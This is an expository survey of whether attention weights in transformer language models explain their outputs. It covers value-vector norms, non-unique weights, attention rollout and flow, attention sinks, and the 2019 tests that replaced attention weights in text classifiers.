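# Do attention weights explain what transformer language models do? Evidence from summarisation and fine-tuning studies

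## What attention weights are and what it would take for them to explain a model

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. For each piece of a text, it computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how strongly that piece draws on every other piece. Anyone with access to a model's internals can display these weights as a heatmap, a coloured grid that highlights the largest ones. Researchers and developers often use heatmaps to explain why a model produced a particular output. Since 2019 they have disagreed over whether the weights can explain this, and much of the disagreement arises because people want the heatmap to explain different things.

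### From text to vectors

A language model operates on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, "interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 becomes "1" and "776" (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026, *HeadVis*). The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding for each token. The first transformer, built for machine translation, used embeddings of 512 numbers (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*). It added a second vector to each embedding to mark the token's place in the sequence, because nothing else in the design represented word order.

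These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, where vectors at different positions affect one another, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

### How one head works

An attention block contains several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. At every position, a head multiplies the incoming vector by three matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine the attention weights. The value is what a position passes on when another position attends to it.

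To find the weights for position *i*, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position *j*, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. It divides each score by the square root of the key length, then applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

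Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The head's result at position *i* is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$r_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant to help training. Dot products of high-dimensional vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would make the softmax's gradient very small, so the network would learn very slowly.

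Take the three tokens "Mary lost her", and suppose that a head computes its result at "her". The keys have four entries, so the divisor is 2. Let the query at "her" be (2, 0, 1, 1). The other numbers, also invented, are these:

| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 2) | (0, 1.33) |
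| lost | (0, 3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0) |
| her | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (2, 2) | (0.49, 0.49) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The last column adds up to (0.58, 1.82), which is the head's output at "her". A heatmap of this head would show the 0.67 as a strong square where the row for "her" meets the column for "Mary", but it would not show the value vectors.

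Each weight also depends on the other tokens' keys. If the text contained a second name with the same key as "Mary", the weight on "Mary" would fall from 0.67 to 0.40, even though the query and the key for "Mary" were unchanged.

### Heads, layers and the paths between them

Another matrix converts each head's result back to full length, and the attention block adds the results of all its heads to the vector that came in. The feed-forward block likewise adds its output. Adding to the vector at a position instead of replacing it is called a residual connection. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the running sum as a channel, the residual stream, through which all the layers communicate. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

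Elhage and colleagues also divide a head into two parts. The query and key matrices determine where information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information moves and how it enters the vector at the destination. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the first part legible, since one can plot it as a heatmap, and the second part opaque, since the numbers in a value vector need not correspond to anything a person could name.

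A heatmap also shows only one head among many. The base version of the 2017 transformer had six encoder layers, which process the source sentence, and six decoder layers, which generate the translation. Each encoder layer had one attention block and each decoder layer had two, with eight heads per block, so one sentence and its translation produce 144 heatmaps. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

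The same formula serves three arrangements, which differ in where the queries, keys and values come from:

- In encoder self-attention, all three come from the same text, and every position can attend to every other, before or after it. BERT, a model that appears in many of the studies of attention, works this way throughout.
- In cross-attention, the queries come from the text that the model is generating, and the keys and values come from the encoded source text. Translation and summarisation models of the 2017 design use it to draw on the source.
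- In decoder self-attention, all three come from the text so far. The model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Decoder-only models such as GPT-3 have no separate encoder, so the user's text and the model's own earlier output sit in one sequence.

### Training a model and switching parts off

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, on large amounts of unlabelled text. Decoder-only models learn to predict the next token, while BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) learns to fill in randomly hidden words using the context on both sides. Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task. For BERT, it requires one additional output layer and labelled examples. Fine-tuning can also change the matrices inside the attention heads, so the same sentence may produce different attention weights before and after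 it.

Ablation means switching off a component of a trained model and measuring what changes. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) did this with a news summariser in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*. They gave each attention head a gate that could block its output, then compared the summaries with the gate open and closed.

### How heatmaps came to serve as explanations

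Attention is older than the transformer. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as one vector of fixed length, and their quality dropped on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes a network that keeps one vector for each source word and computes a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation. On English-to-French translation, this raised the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

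In translation, the weights had a natural meaning. A grid of them looks like an alignment, which translators and linguists had long drawn to link each word of a translation to the source words it renders. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", two words further along. For the "l'" of "l'homme", the network put weight on both "the" and "man", which is sensible because the form of the French article depends on the noun. Bahdanau and colleagues read the grids as showing which source positions the network "considered more important when generating the target word".

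In translation, attention weights can also be compared with correct alignments. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) printed the two side by side for their models in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*. They found their patterns less sharp than those of Bahdanau and colleagues, and suggested that German might be harder to translate into than French.

Vaswani and colleagues, who designed the transformer, carried the habit over to self-attention, where no such standard exists. They wrote that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printed examples in an appendix. In one, several heads link the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. In another, two heads appear to connect "its" with the noun it stands for. *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), describes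 later interactive tools that draw attention as grids or as lines between words, including some that let a user change the weights by hand and watch the effect.

*Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* (ter Hoeve, van der Wees and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons to doubt that attention weights explain a model's output. First, authors usually pick the heatmaps they print, so a striking one may not be typical. Second, a lot of computation takes place between an input token and the vector that a weight applies to, so it is unclear whether that vector still represents the token. Even in 2014, each source vector in Bahdanau and colleagues' model contained information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words around its own position. Third, different weights can lead to the same output, an objection that became the centre of the 2019 dispute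 over text classifiers.

### Transparency, explanation, faithfulness and plausibility

Baan and colleagues distinguish transparency, which is about what is happening inside the model, from explanation, which is about why the model produced a particular output. A printout of every number in the network would technically reveal everything, but they do not count it as transparency because a person could not understand it.

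An explanation can also be judged by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what made the model produce its output, and its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often conflate the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never carried out.

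Human approval cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. People need the explanation because they do not already know how the model reached its output, so their judgement measures only how plausible it is. Comparing an explanation with correct answers that people have supplied has the same limitation. For example, a close match between attention weights and a linguist's word alignment shows that the weights look right to a linguist, but it is weaker evidence about what drove the translation.

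An explanation must also do more than help its users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the model produced those outputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility as a third property to measure separately.

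Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against classing explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simplifies the model, so it will always fail on some input. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. An attention heatmap might then be good enough for one use and misleading for another.

### Three questions for a heatmap

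A reader could take the strong square between "her" and "Mary" to mean at least three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that this head moves information from "Mary" to "her", that the word "Mary" caused the model's next word, or that the model represents "her" as referring to Mary.

Attention weights come closest to explaining a model when the question is where a head routes information, because they are part of the routing. For one head and one text, they give the exact share that each position's value vector receives. Researchers need many varied texts to say what the head does in general. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had described as measuring the length of a line of text. On a broad sample, they found that it also linked the two halves of split years and the parts of split words.

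A researcher also needs to know what information the vector at the attended position holds. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having a laugh, with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". The heatmap showed the correct position, but a reader would have been wrong to conclude from it that the head was responding to the word "a" itself.

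**Which input words caused the output?** The answer is an attribution, a score for how much each input token contributed to the whole model's output. People use attention weights as attributions, but a heatmap of those weights covers only one head, so they first have to choose a head or combine many.

The direct way to test whether attention weights explain an output is to change the input. The simplest version, described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), is to delete a token and record how far the probability of the output falls. If an attention heatmap identifies the important words, erasing the words with the highest weights should change the output (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should leave it much the same (sufficiency).

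Deletion tests are also flawed because they treat words as if they contributed independently, so they can miss a word's importance when another word duplicates its meaning. They also produce broken sentences unlike those in the training data, and Zhao and colleagues note that models sometimes remain highly confident when the remaining words make no sense. A mismatch between attention and one deletion test is therefore evidence against the heatmap, but does not prove it wrong.

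**What linguistic knowledge does the model encode?** An answer to this question covers more than a single output. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input and tries to predict a property such as each word's part of speech. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain this information. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that it does not show that the model uses the information to produce its output.

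Attention patterns have the same weakness. A head may link pronouns to nouns in every sentence of a test set even though later layers do not use the result, or it may follow a simpler cue, such as which capitalised word is nearest. A researcher can rule out the cue by comparing the task with a control task that has the same form of input and output but that a model can learn without the knowledge in question. Testing whether the model uses the pattern requires disturbing it, for instance by ablating the head, and checking whether the model then gets pronouns wrong.

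## What an attention weight leaves out: the mathematical evidence

An attention weight is the exact share that one value vector receives in one head. Reading it as a measure of a word's influence assumes that the value vectors are about equally long, that no other weights would have given the same result, and that each position still represents its own word. These assumptions often fail. Some of the evidence for this follows from how a head computes its output, so it needs no experiment.

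### Long and short value vectors

A token with an attention weight of 0.7 and a value vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.35, while a token with a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of length 4 contributes one of length 1.2. A heatmap of the weights would show the first token as more than twice as important, although the second contributes a vector more than three times as long.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the weighted vector:

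$$\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector that enters the head at position *j*, and $f$ applies the head's value matrix and then its output matrix, since both can change a vector's length.

They applied the measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Clark and colleagues had earlier found that many of BERT's heads put very large weights on punctuation and on two special tokens, a classification token at the start of the input and a separator after each paragraph. Measured by vector length, these tokens contributed little. Heavier weights on the separator tended to fall on shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), while for ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Clark and colleagues had suggested that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to gather. The short vectors explain how this could work, since a head can put a large weight on the separator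 and still add little to its output.

The measure also showed that BERT tends to give rarer words longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), whereas the attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). When Kobayashi and colleagues left out punctuation and special tokens, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT's heads therefore discount common words mainly by shortening their vectors, which a heatmap of attention weights does not show.

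In a German-to-English translation model, the researchers matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight, and then with the one that had the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the second method lowered the error rate against human alignments from 29.8% to 25.0%. This makes the alignments more plausible, though not necessarily more faithful. A vector's length also doesn't capture its direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions would both score highly even though they can cancel out when the head adds them.

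### Different weights with the same result

If three tokens have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), the attention weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) both give the output (0.5, 0.5). A heatmap of the first set of weights would show attention mostly on the first two tokens, and a heatmap of the second would show nearly all of it on the third, but the later layers would receive the same vector in both cases.

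In general, one can change each weight $a_j$ by an amount $\delta_j$ without affecting the head's output if

$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0, \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0, \qquad a_j + \delta_j \ge 0 \text{ for every } j.$$

The first condition keeps the output the same, and the other two ensure that the new weights are non-negative and sum to 1. In the example, any small multiple of (−1, −1, 2) satisfies all three conditions.

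With three tokens, the weights can change without changing the output only because the third value vector lies exactly halfway between the other two. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that longer texts allow such changes without this coincidence. If value vectors have $d_v$ entries, at most $d_v$ of them can be linearly independent. With *n* tokens, there are at least $n - d_v$ independent ways to change the weights without changing the output, and requiring the weights to sum to 1 removes at most one. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 independent changes and a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447. Softmax makes every weight positive, so any of these changes is possible if it is small enough.

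The proof does not show how large the step can be. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the other weights can fall only slightly, and the alternative heatmaps may look much like the original. Whether very different weights exist in practice is partly an empirical question, and researchers have searched for them in trained text classifiers.

A model also has to compute its weights from queries and keys, which limits the weights it can produce. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) analyses this step, which Brunner and colleagues' proof leaves out. With the keys fixed, each score is the dot product of one key with the same query, so the list of scores can vary in only as many independent ways as a key has entries. No query may be able to produce many of the alternative weights.

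This reply weakens the claim that the model could just as well have attended elsewhere. But part of the weights it computed may still have no effect on its output. Brunner and colleagues proposed removing that part, and they call the remainder effective attention. In the three-token example, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, 0, 1) both have the effective attention (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which does not closely resemble either heatmap. In BERT, the correction removed the peak of attention on the separator in the middle layers, which agrees with the measurements of vector length. Effective and ordinary attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer.

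Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so its weights are no longer shares of a whole. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another correction, "efficient" attention, which is unique and remains a probability distribution. Kobayashi and colleagues also object that effective attention removes only what cancels out completely and ignores the lengths of the remaining vectors.

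### Mixing across layers

Even a perfect account of one head would describe only the vectors that enter it. After the first layer, each of these vectors combines information from several tokens.

Brunner and colleagues measured how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. They used gradients, which show how much a vector inside the model changes when an input token changes slightly, and expressed each token's effect as a share of the total. A token's median share in the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at about 30% of positions.

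The positions kept some of their identity. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer back to the input embeddings, and it picked out the right token from those in the same sentence 93% of the time. We can therefore identify the word a vector started from even when most of what affects it came from other positions. This makes it reasonable to label a row or column of a heatmap with that word, as long as the word isn't treated as the only source of the vector's content.

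*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both first average the attention weights across the heads in each layer. To account for the residual connection, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged, they then halve every weight and add 0.5 to the weight from each position to itself.

Suppose that a two-layer model reads "Mary lost her". In layer 1, "lost" gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.2 to itself, and "her" gives 0.4 to "Mary" and 0.6 to itself. In layer 2, "her" gives 0.8 to "lost" and 0.2 to itself. After the adjustment, the weights are:

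- layer 1: "lost" gives 0.4 to "Mary" and 0.6 to itself
- layer 1: "her" gives 0.2 to "Mary" and 0.8 to itself
- layer 2: "her" gives 0.4 to "lost" and 0.6 to itself.

Information from "Mary" can reach the final vector at "her" through "lost" or through the earlier vector at "her". Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28. Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes, so a path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe must share its capacity. The path through "lost" carries 0.4 and the other carries 0.2, for a total of 0.6.

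| Score at "her" after layer 2 | Mary | lost | her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight in layer 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Rollout | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Flow | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The layer-2 heatmap shows no attention to "Mary", while rollout and flow both indicate a substantial connection. Only the rollout scores sum to 1.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer model trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation between these changes and each method's scores was 0.29 for ordinary attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In a second test, they compared the scores with gradients on a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Rollout and flow had almost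 no advantage there, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attention.

This result is unsurprising, because rollout and flow leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, and give the residual connection the same strength everywhere. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

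In decoder-only models, every position can attend to the first tokens but few can attend to the last, so Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour the start of the text unless corrected. *AtMan* (2023), which introduced an attribution method that suppresses attention to chosen tokens, adapted rollout to a generative model for comparison. On a question-answering dataset, rollout scored 23.1 for average precision and AtMan scored 73.7. The comparison favours AtMan, since its developers ran it and rollout was designed for encoders.

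Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, examined separately how attention weights relate to a head's immediate inputs and to the original words. They used 1,800 examples, each limited to 64 tokens to avoid the problem of non-unique weights. For each head, they compared the attention weights with gradients with respect to the vectors entering the head and with gradients with respect to the input tokens.

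The correlation exceeded 0.85 in 90% of heads for the vectors entering the head. For the input tokens, it was below 0.5 in most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. Attention weights thus described well how a head used the vectors it received, but were a poor guide to which input tokens its output depended on.

The local half of this result is weaker than it looks. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the gradient of a weighted sum with respect to one of its terms is the weight itself, so gradients and attention both ignore the size of the vector and agree partly by construction. The same issue affects a disagreement about BERT's separator token. Pascual and colleagues concluded that the model stores general context there and that heads collect it, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues found that heads collect very little. Pascual and colleagues' figures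 are shares that always sum to 1, so they can show where a head's information comes from but not how much there is.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an early example of an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its meaning. In decoder-only models the sink is usually the first token, often a special token that marks the start of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that 46% of heads in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version gave this token more than 0.8 of their attention on average.

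Softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1, so the head cannot attend to nothing. It can still output almost nothing by attending mostly to one token, called an attention sink, whose value vector is nearly zero. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found this arrangement in Llama 3 8B, where the first token had a much shorter value vector than the other tokens but a key that pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries.

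If token 1 is the sink and its value is close to zero, the head's result is approximately

$$r_i \approx (1-a_{i1}) \sum_{j>1} \frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{i1}}\, v_j .$$

The sum is what the head would output if it ignored the sink and rescaled its other weights to add up to 1. The factor in front scales that output down, so a weight of 0.9 on the sink leaves a tenth of it. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this factor as an implicit gate. The weight on the sink therefore gives information about how active the head is, not about the first token.

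Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the start token, which has the shortest value vector of the tokens in their example.

When a researcher averages attention over heads, the first token, an attention sink, gets the highest score almost regardless of the text. Rollout makes this worse. If every position gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token in every layer, the residual adjustment reduces that to 0.4, leaving 0.6 for other tokens. After ten layers, all the other tokens together have only $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, of the score.

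Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights creates a different error. A head with 0.98 of its attention on the sink and 0.02 on "Mary" would appear to attend only to "Mary", although it contributes almost nothing. Weighting by vector length avoids this because the head's contribution still appears small.

Sinks can also form away from the start of the text. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in NLLB-200, a translation model, sinks form on punctuation and on the tokens that name the language. Since these tokens are easy to identify, the researchers recommend filtering them out before using the weights to extract word alignments or compare sentences.

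To study why models develop attention sinks, Gu and colleagues trained small models from scratch and saw sinks appear between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which does not force the weights to sum to 1, sinks did not appear in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax transformers need an attention sink to solve some tasks. In the proof, the model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger token and zero at every other token. If a one-layer model gives ordinary tokens a noticeable share of attention where it should output zero, their value vectors have to be close to zero, and the model then cannot output their average at the trigger. To make its error vanish, it has to put nearly all its attention on the start token at every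 non-trigger position, which makes the start token a sink. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at least one position. A head that uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not make the rest sum to 1, solves the same task without a sink.

Barbero and colleagues explain why inactive heads would be useful to a model. Repeated attention blends the vectors at different positions, and in a deep model or a long text they could become too similar to tell apart. In Gemma 7B, a small change of wording, such as replacing "greatest" with "best", spread further through the model when the researchers removed the start token. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on different text lengths, and found almost no attention sinks at 128 tokens but strong ones at longer lengths.

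In another experiment, deleting the start token from the input of a model always trained with it raised the prediction error (loss) from 2.69 to 7.56. This shows the model depended on the token, but the deletion also gave it a kind of input that was absent from its training. Models trained without a fixed start token formed a sink on whichever token came first, and their loss was similar to the first model's before the deletion.

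These accounts are compatible, because models benefit from heads that can do nothing, and a sink is one way for a head to do nothing under softmax. They do not imply that every sink arises in the same way. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the sink in GPT-2 and notes that other models lacking one or another of them still have sinks. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) also notes that sinks that look the same on a heatmap can come from different computations.

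Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave each head a gate that multiplies its result by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the current position. In models with 15 billion parameters, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models predicted text slightly better. When all heads shared a gate, the share was still 30.1%, which suggests that each head needs its own way to switch off.

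The experiment also tested an earlier explanation of sinks based on massive activations, a few extremely large numbers in the model's internal vectors. Sinks and massive activations often occur together. But when Qiu and colleagues gated the value vectors instead, the largest activations fell from about 1,053 to 125 while the first token still received 29.7% of attention, so massive activations are not necessary for a sink.

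*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that this evidence covers only texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and that the systems now in use differ from those tested in both text length and architecture.

A gated model has cleaner heatmaps, but they are not necessarily easier to interpret, because they no longer show whether a head is active. The gate values in Qiu and colleagues' best model averaged 0.116, so a weight of 0.7 may belong to a head whose output the gate has reduced almost to zero. A reader has to check the gate as well. *Softpick* (2025) changes the softmax so that weights can be exactly zero. In its models of 340 million parameters, an inactive head appears as a row of zeros.

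### A formal comparison with other explanations

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out exactly how attention relates to two common kinds of attribution. To make this possible, they studied a simple classifier with one layer of attention heads and a linear output. With a single head, its score for a text is

$$f = \sum_t a_t \,(w \cdot v_t),$$

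where $a_t$ is the attention weight on token *t*, $v_t$ is its value vector and *w* holds the weights of the output layer. A positive score means a positive review, for example. If a word has an attention weight of 0.3 and $w \cdot v_t = -2$, it lowers the score by 0.6. If another word has a weight of 0.6 and $w \cdot v_t = 0$, it adds nothing. A heatmap would show the second word as twice as important as the first, and would not show that the first counts against a positive verdict.

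Gradient explanations ask how the score changes with a small change to the token's embedding $e_t$. For this model, the answer is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = a_t W_v^\top w + \frac{a_t}{\sqrt{d_k}} \; w\cdot\Big(v_t - \sum_s a_s v_s\Big)\, W_k^\top q ,$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the value and key matrices and *q* is the query. The first term is the effect of changing the token's value. The second arises because changing the token also changes its key, which shifts attention towards it or away from it. Whether that shift raises the score depends on how the token's value compares with the average.

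The attention weight multiplies both terms, which helps to explain why attention and gradients sometimes agree. It also makes a low weight more informative than a high one in this model, because a token with almost no attention has almost no gradient unless the other factors are very large, while a token with a lot of attention may also have a small gradient.

LIME, the other method, removes random sets of words from the text, records the model's scores, and fits a simple linear model to them. For long texts in which no word repeats, Lopardo and colleagues proved that the importance it gives to a word is approximately

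$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(a_t\, w\cdot v_t - a'_t\, w\cdot v'_t\right),$$

where $a'_t$ and $v'_t$ are the attention weight and value of the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's place. Apart from the constant, the first product is the word's own contribution to the score. The second shows that the explanation depends on the choice of placeholder: a word that contributes as much as the placeholder would receives an importance of about zero.

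In one review, every method rated the word "questionable" as important, but only LIME and a version of the gradient method that multiplies by the embedding showed that it counted against a positive verdict. Only attention ranked "popular" highest.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention weights alone. The formulas for their classifier support this, since both methods account for the value vectors and the output layer. The formulas do not prove that either method is faithful in a deep model. In such a model, approximation errors can build up from layer to layer, and a token that receives little attention in one layer may still affect the output through another.

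## Tests that replace the attention weights in text classifiers

Mathematically, different attention weights can give the same output, but that fact does not establish how much a trained model's attention weights can change before its prediction changes. In 2019, several researchers measured this by shuffling, deleting and replacing the attention weights in text classifiers.

Most of these classifiers were recurrent networks rather than transformers. The usual choice was a BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector called a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and the classifier makes its prediction from the weighted sum. Each text has only one set of weights, with no heads or layers to choose between, so a heatmap of them has a better chance of explaining the output than in a transformer. However, the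 hidden state at one word can contain information about any other word in the text.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on seven classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital records. They also tested them on question answering and on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

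To test the first property, they compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of deleting each word in turn. They held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradients, which therefore leave out any effect a word has on the weights.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs in a text that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in the opposite order. Without ties, a tau of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, and a tau of 0.08 means they agree on 54%, little better than chance.

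The table gives the mean tau between attention and each measure, or the range across classes where a dataset has several. The averaging encoder transforms each word separately before the attention layer, so its vectors contain no information about neighbouring words.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
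| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| bAbI questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| SNLI (natural language inference) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The attention weights agreed much better with gradients when the encoder did not mix information between words. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the weaker agreement. Any word in the text may have influenced the hidden states that the attention layer weights, but the heatmap shows those weights as if they applied to the original words.

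Kendall's tau counts the order of two unimportant words as much as the order of two decisive ones. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) objects that the resulting noise often makes the correlations misleading. Jain and Wallace acknowledged the problem but doubted that it explained their result. Noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet except on SNLI, these agreed with each other more closely on average than either did with attention, by more than 0.2. Noise would also not explain why the averaging encoder scored higher.

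The 2020 paper also gives some support to their diagnosis. It presents an LSTM whose hidden states differ more from one another, and compares attention with gradients using Pearson correlation, which depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The correlation was on average 65% higher, in relative terms, than in an ordinary LSTM.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace first randomly shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had originally received a large weight.

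In one negative film review, the attention heatmap highlighted "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". The model scored the review 0.01, where 1 is positive, and shuffling the attention weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. For one alternative set of weights $\alpha'$, the problem is

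$$\max_{\alpha'} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}(\alpha'), \hat{y}(\alpha)) \le \epsilon .$$

Total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the prediction. With two classes, it is the change in the probability of either class. Jain and Wallace allowed a change of 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two attention distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they put weight on entirely different words. In a two-word text, swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a JSD of 0.37.

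The search often found weights close to the maximum distance from the original ones. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" while the score stayed at 0.01. A reader who saw only the second heatmap might conclude that "was" had made the review negative.

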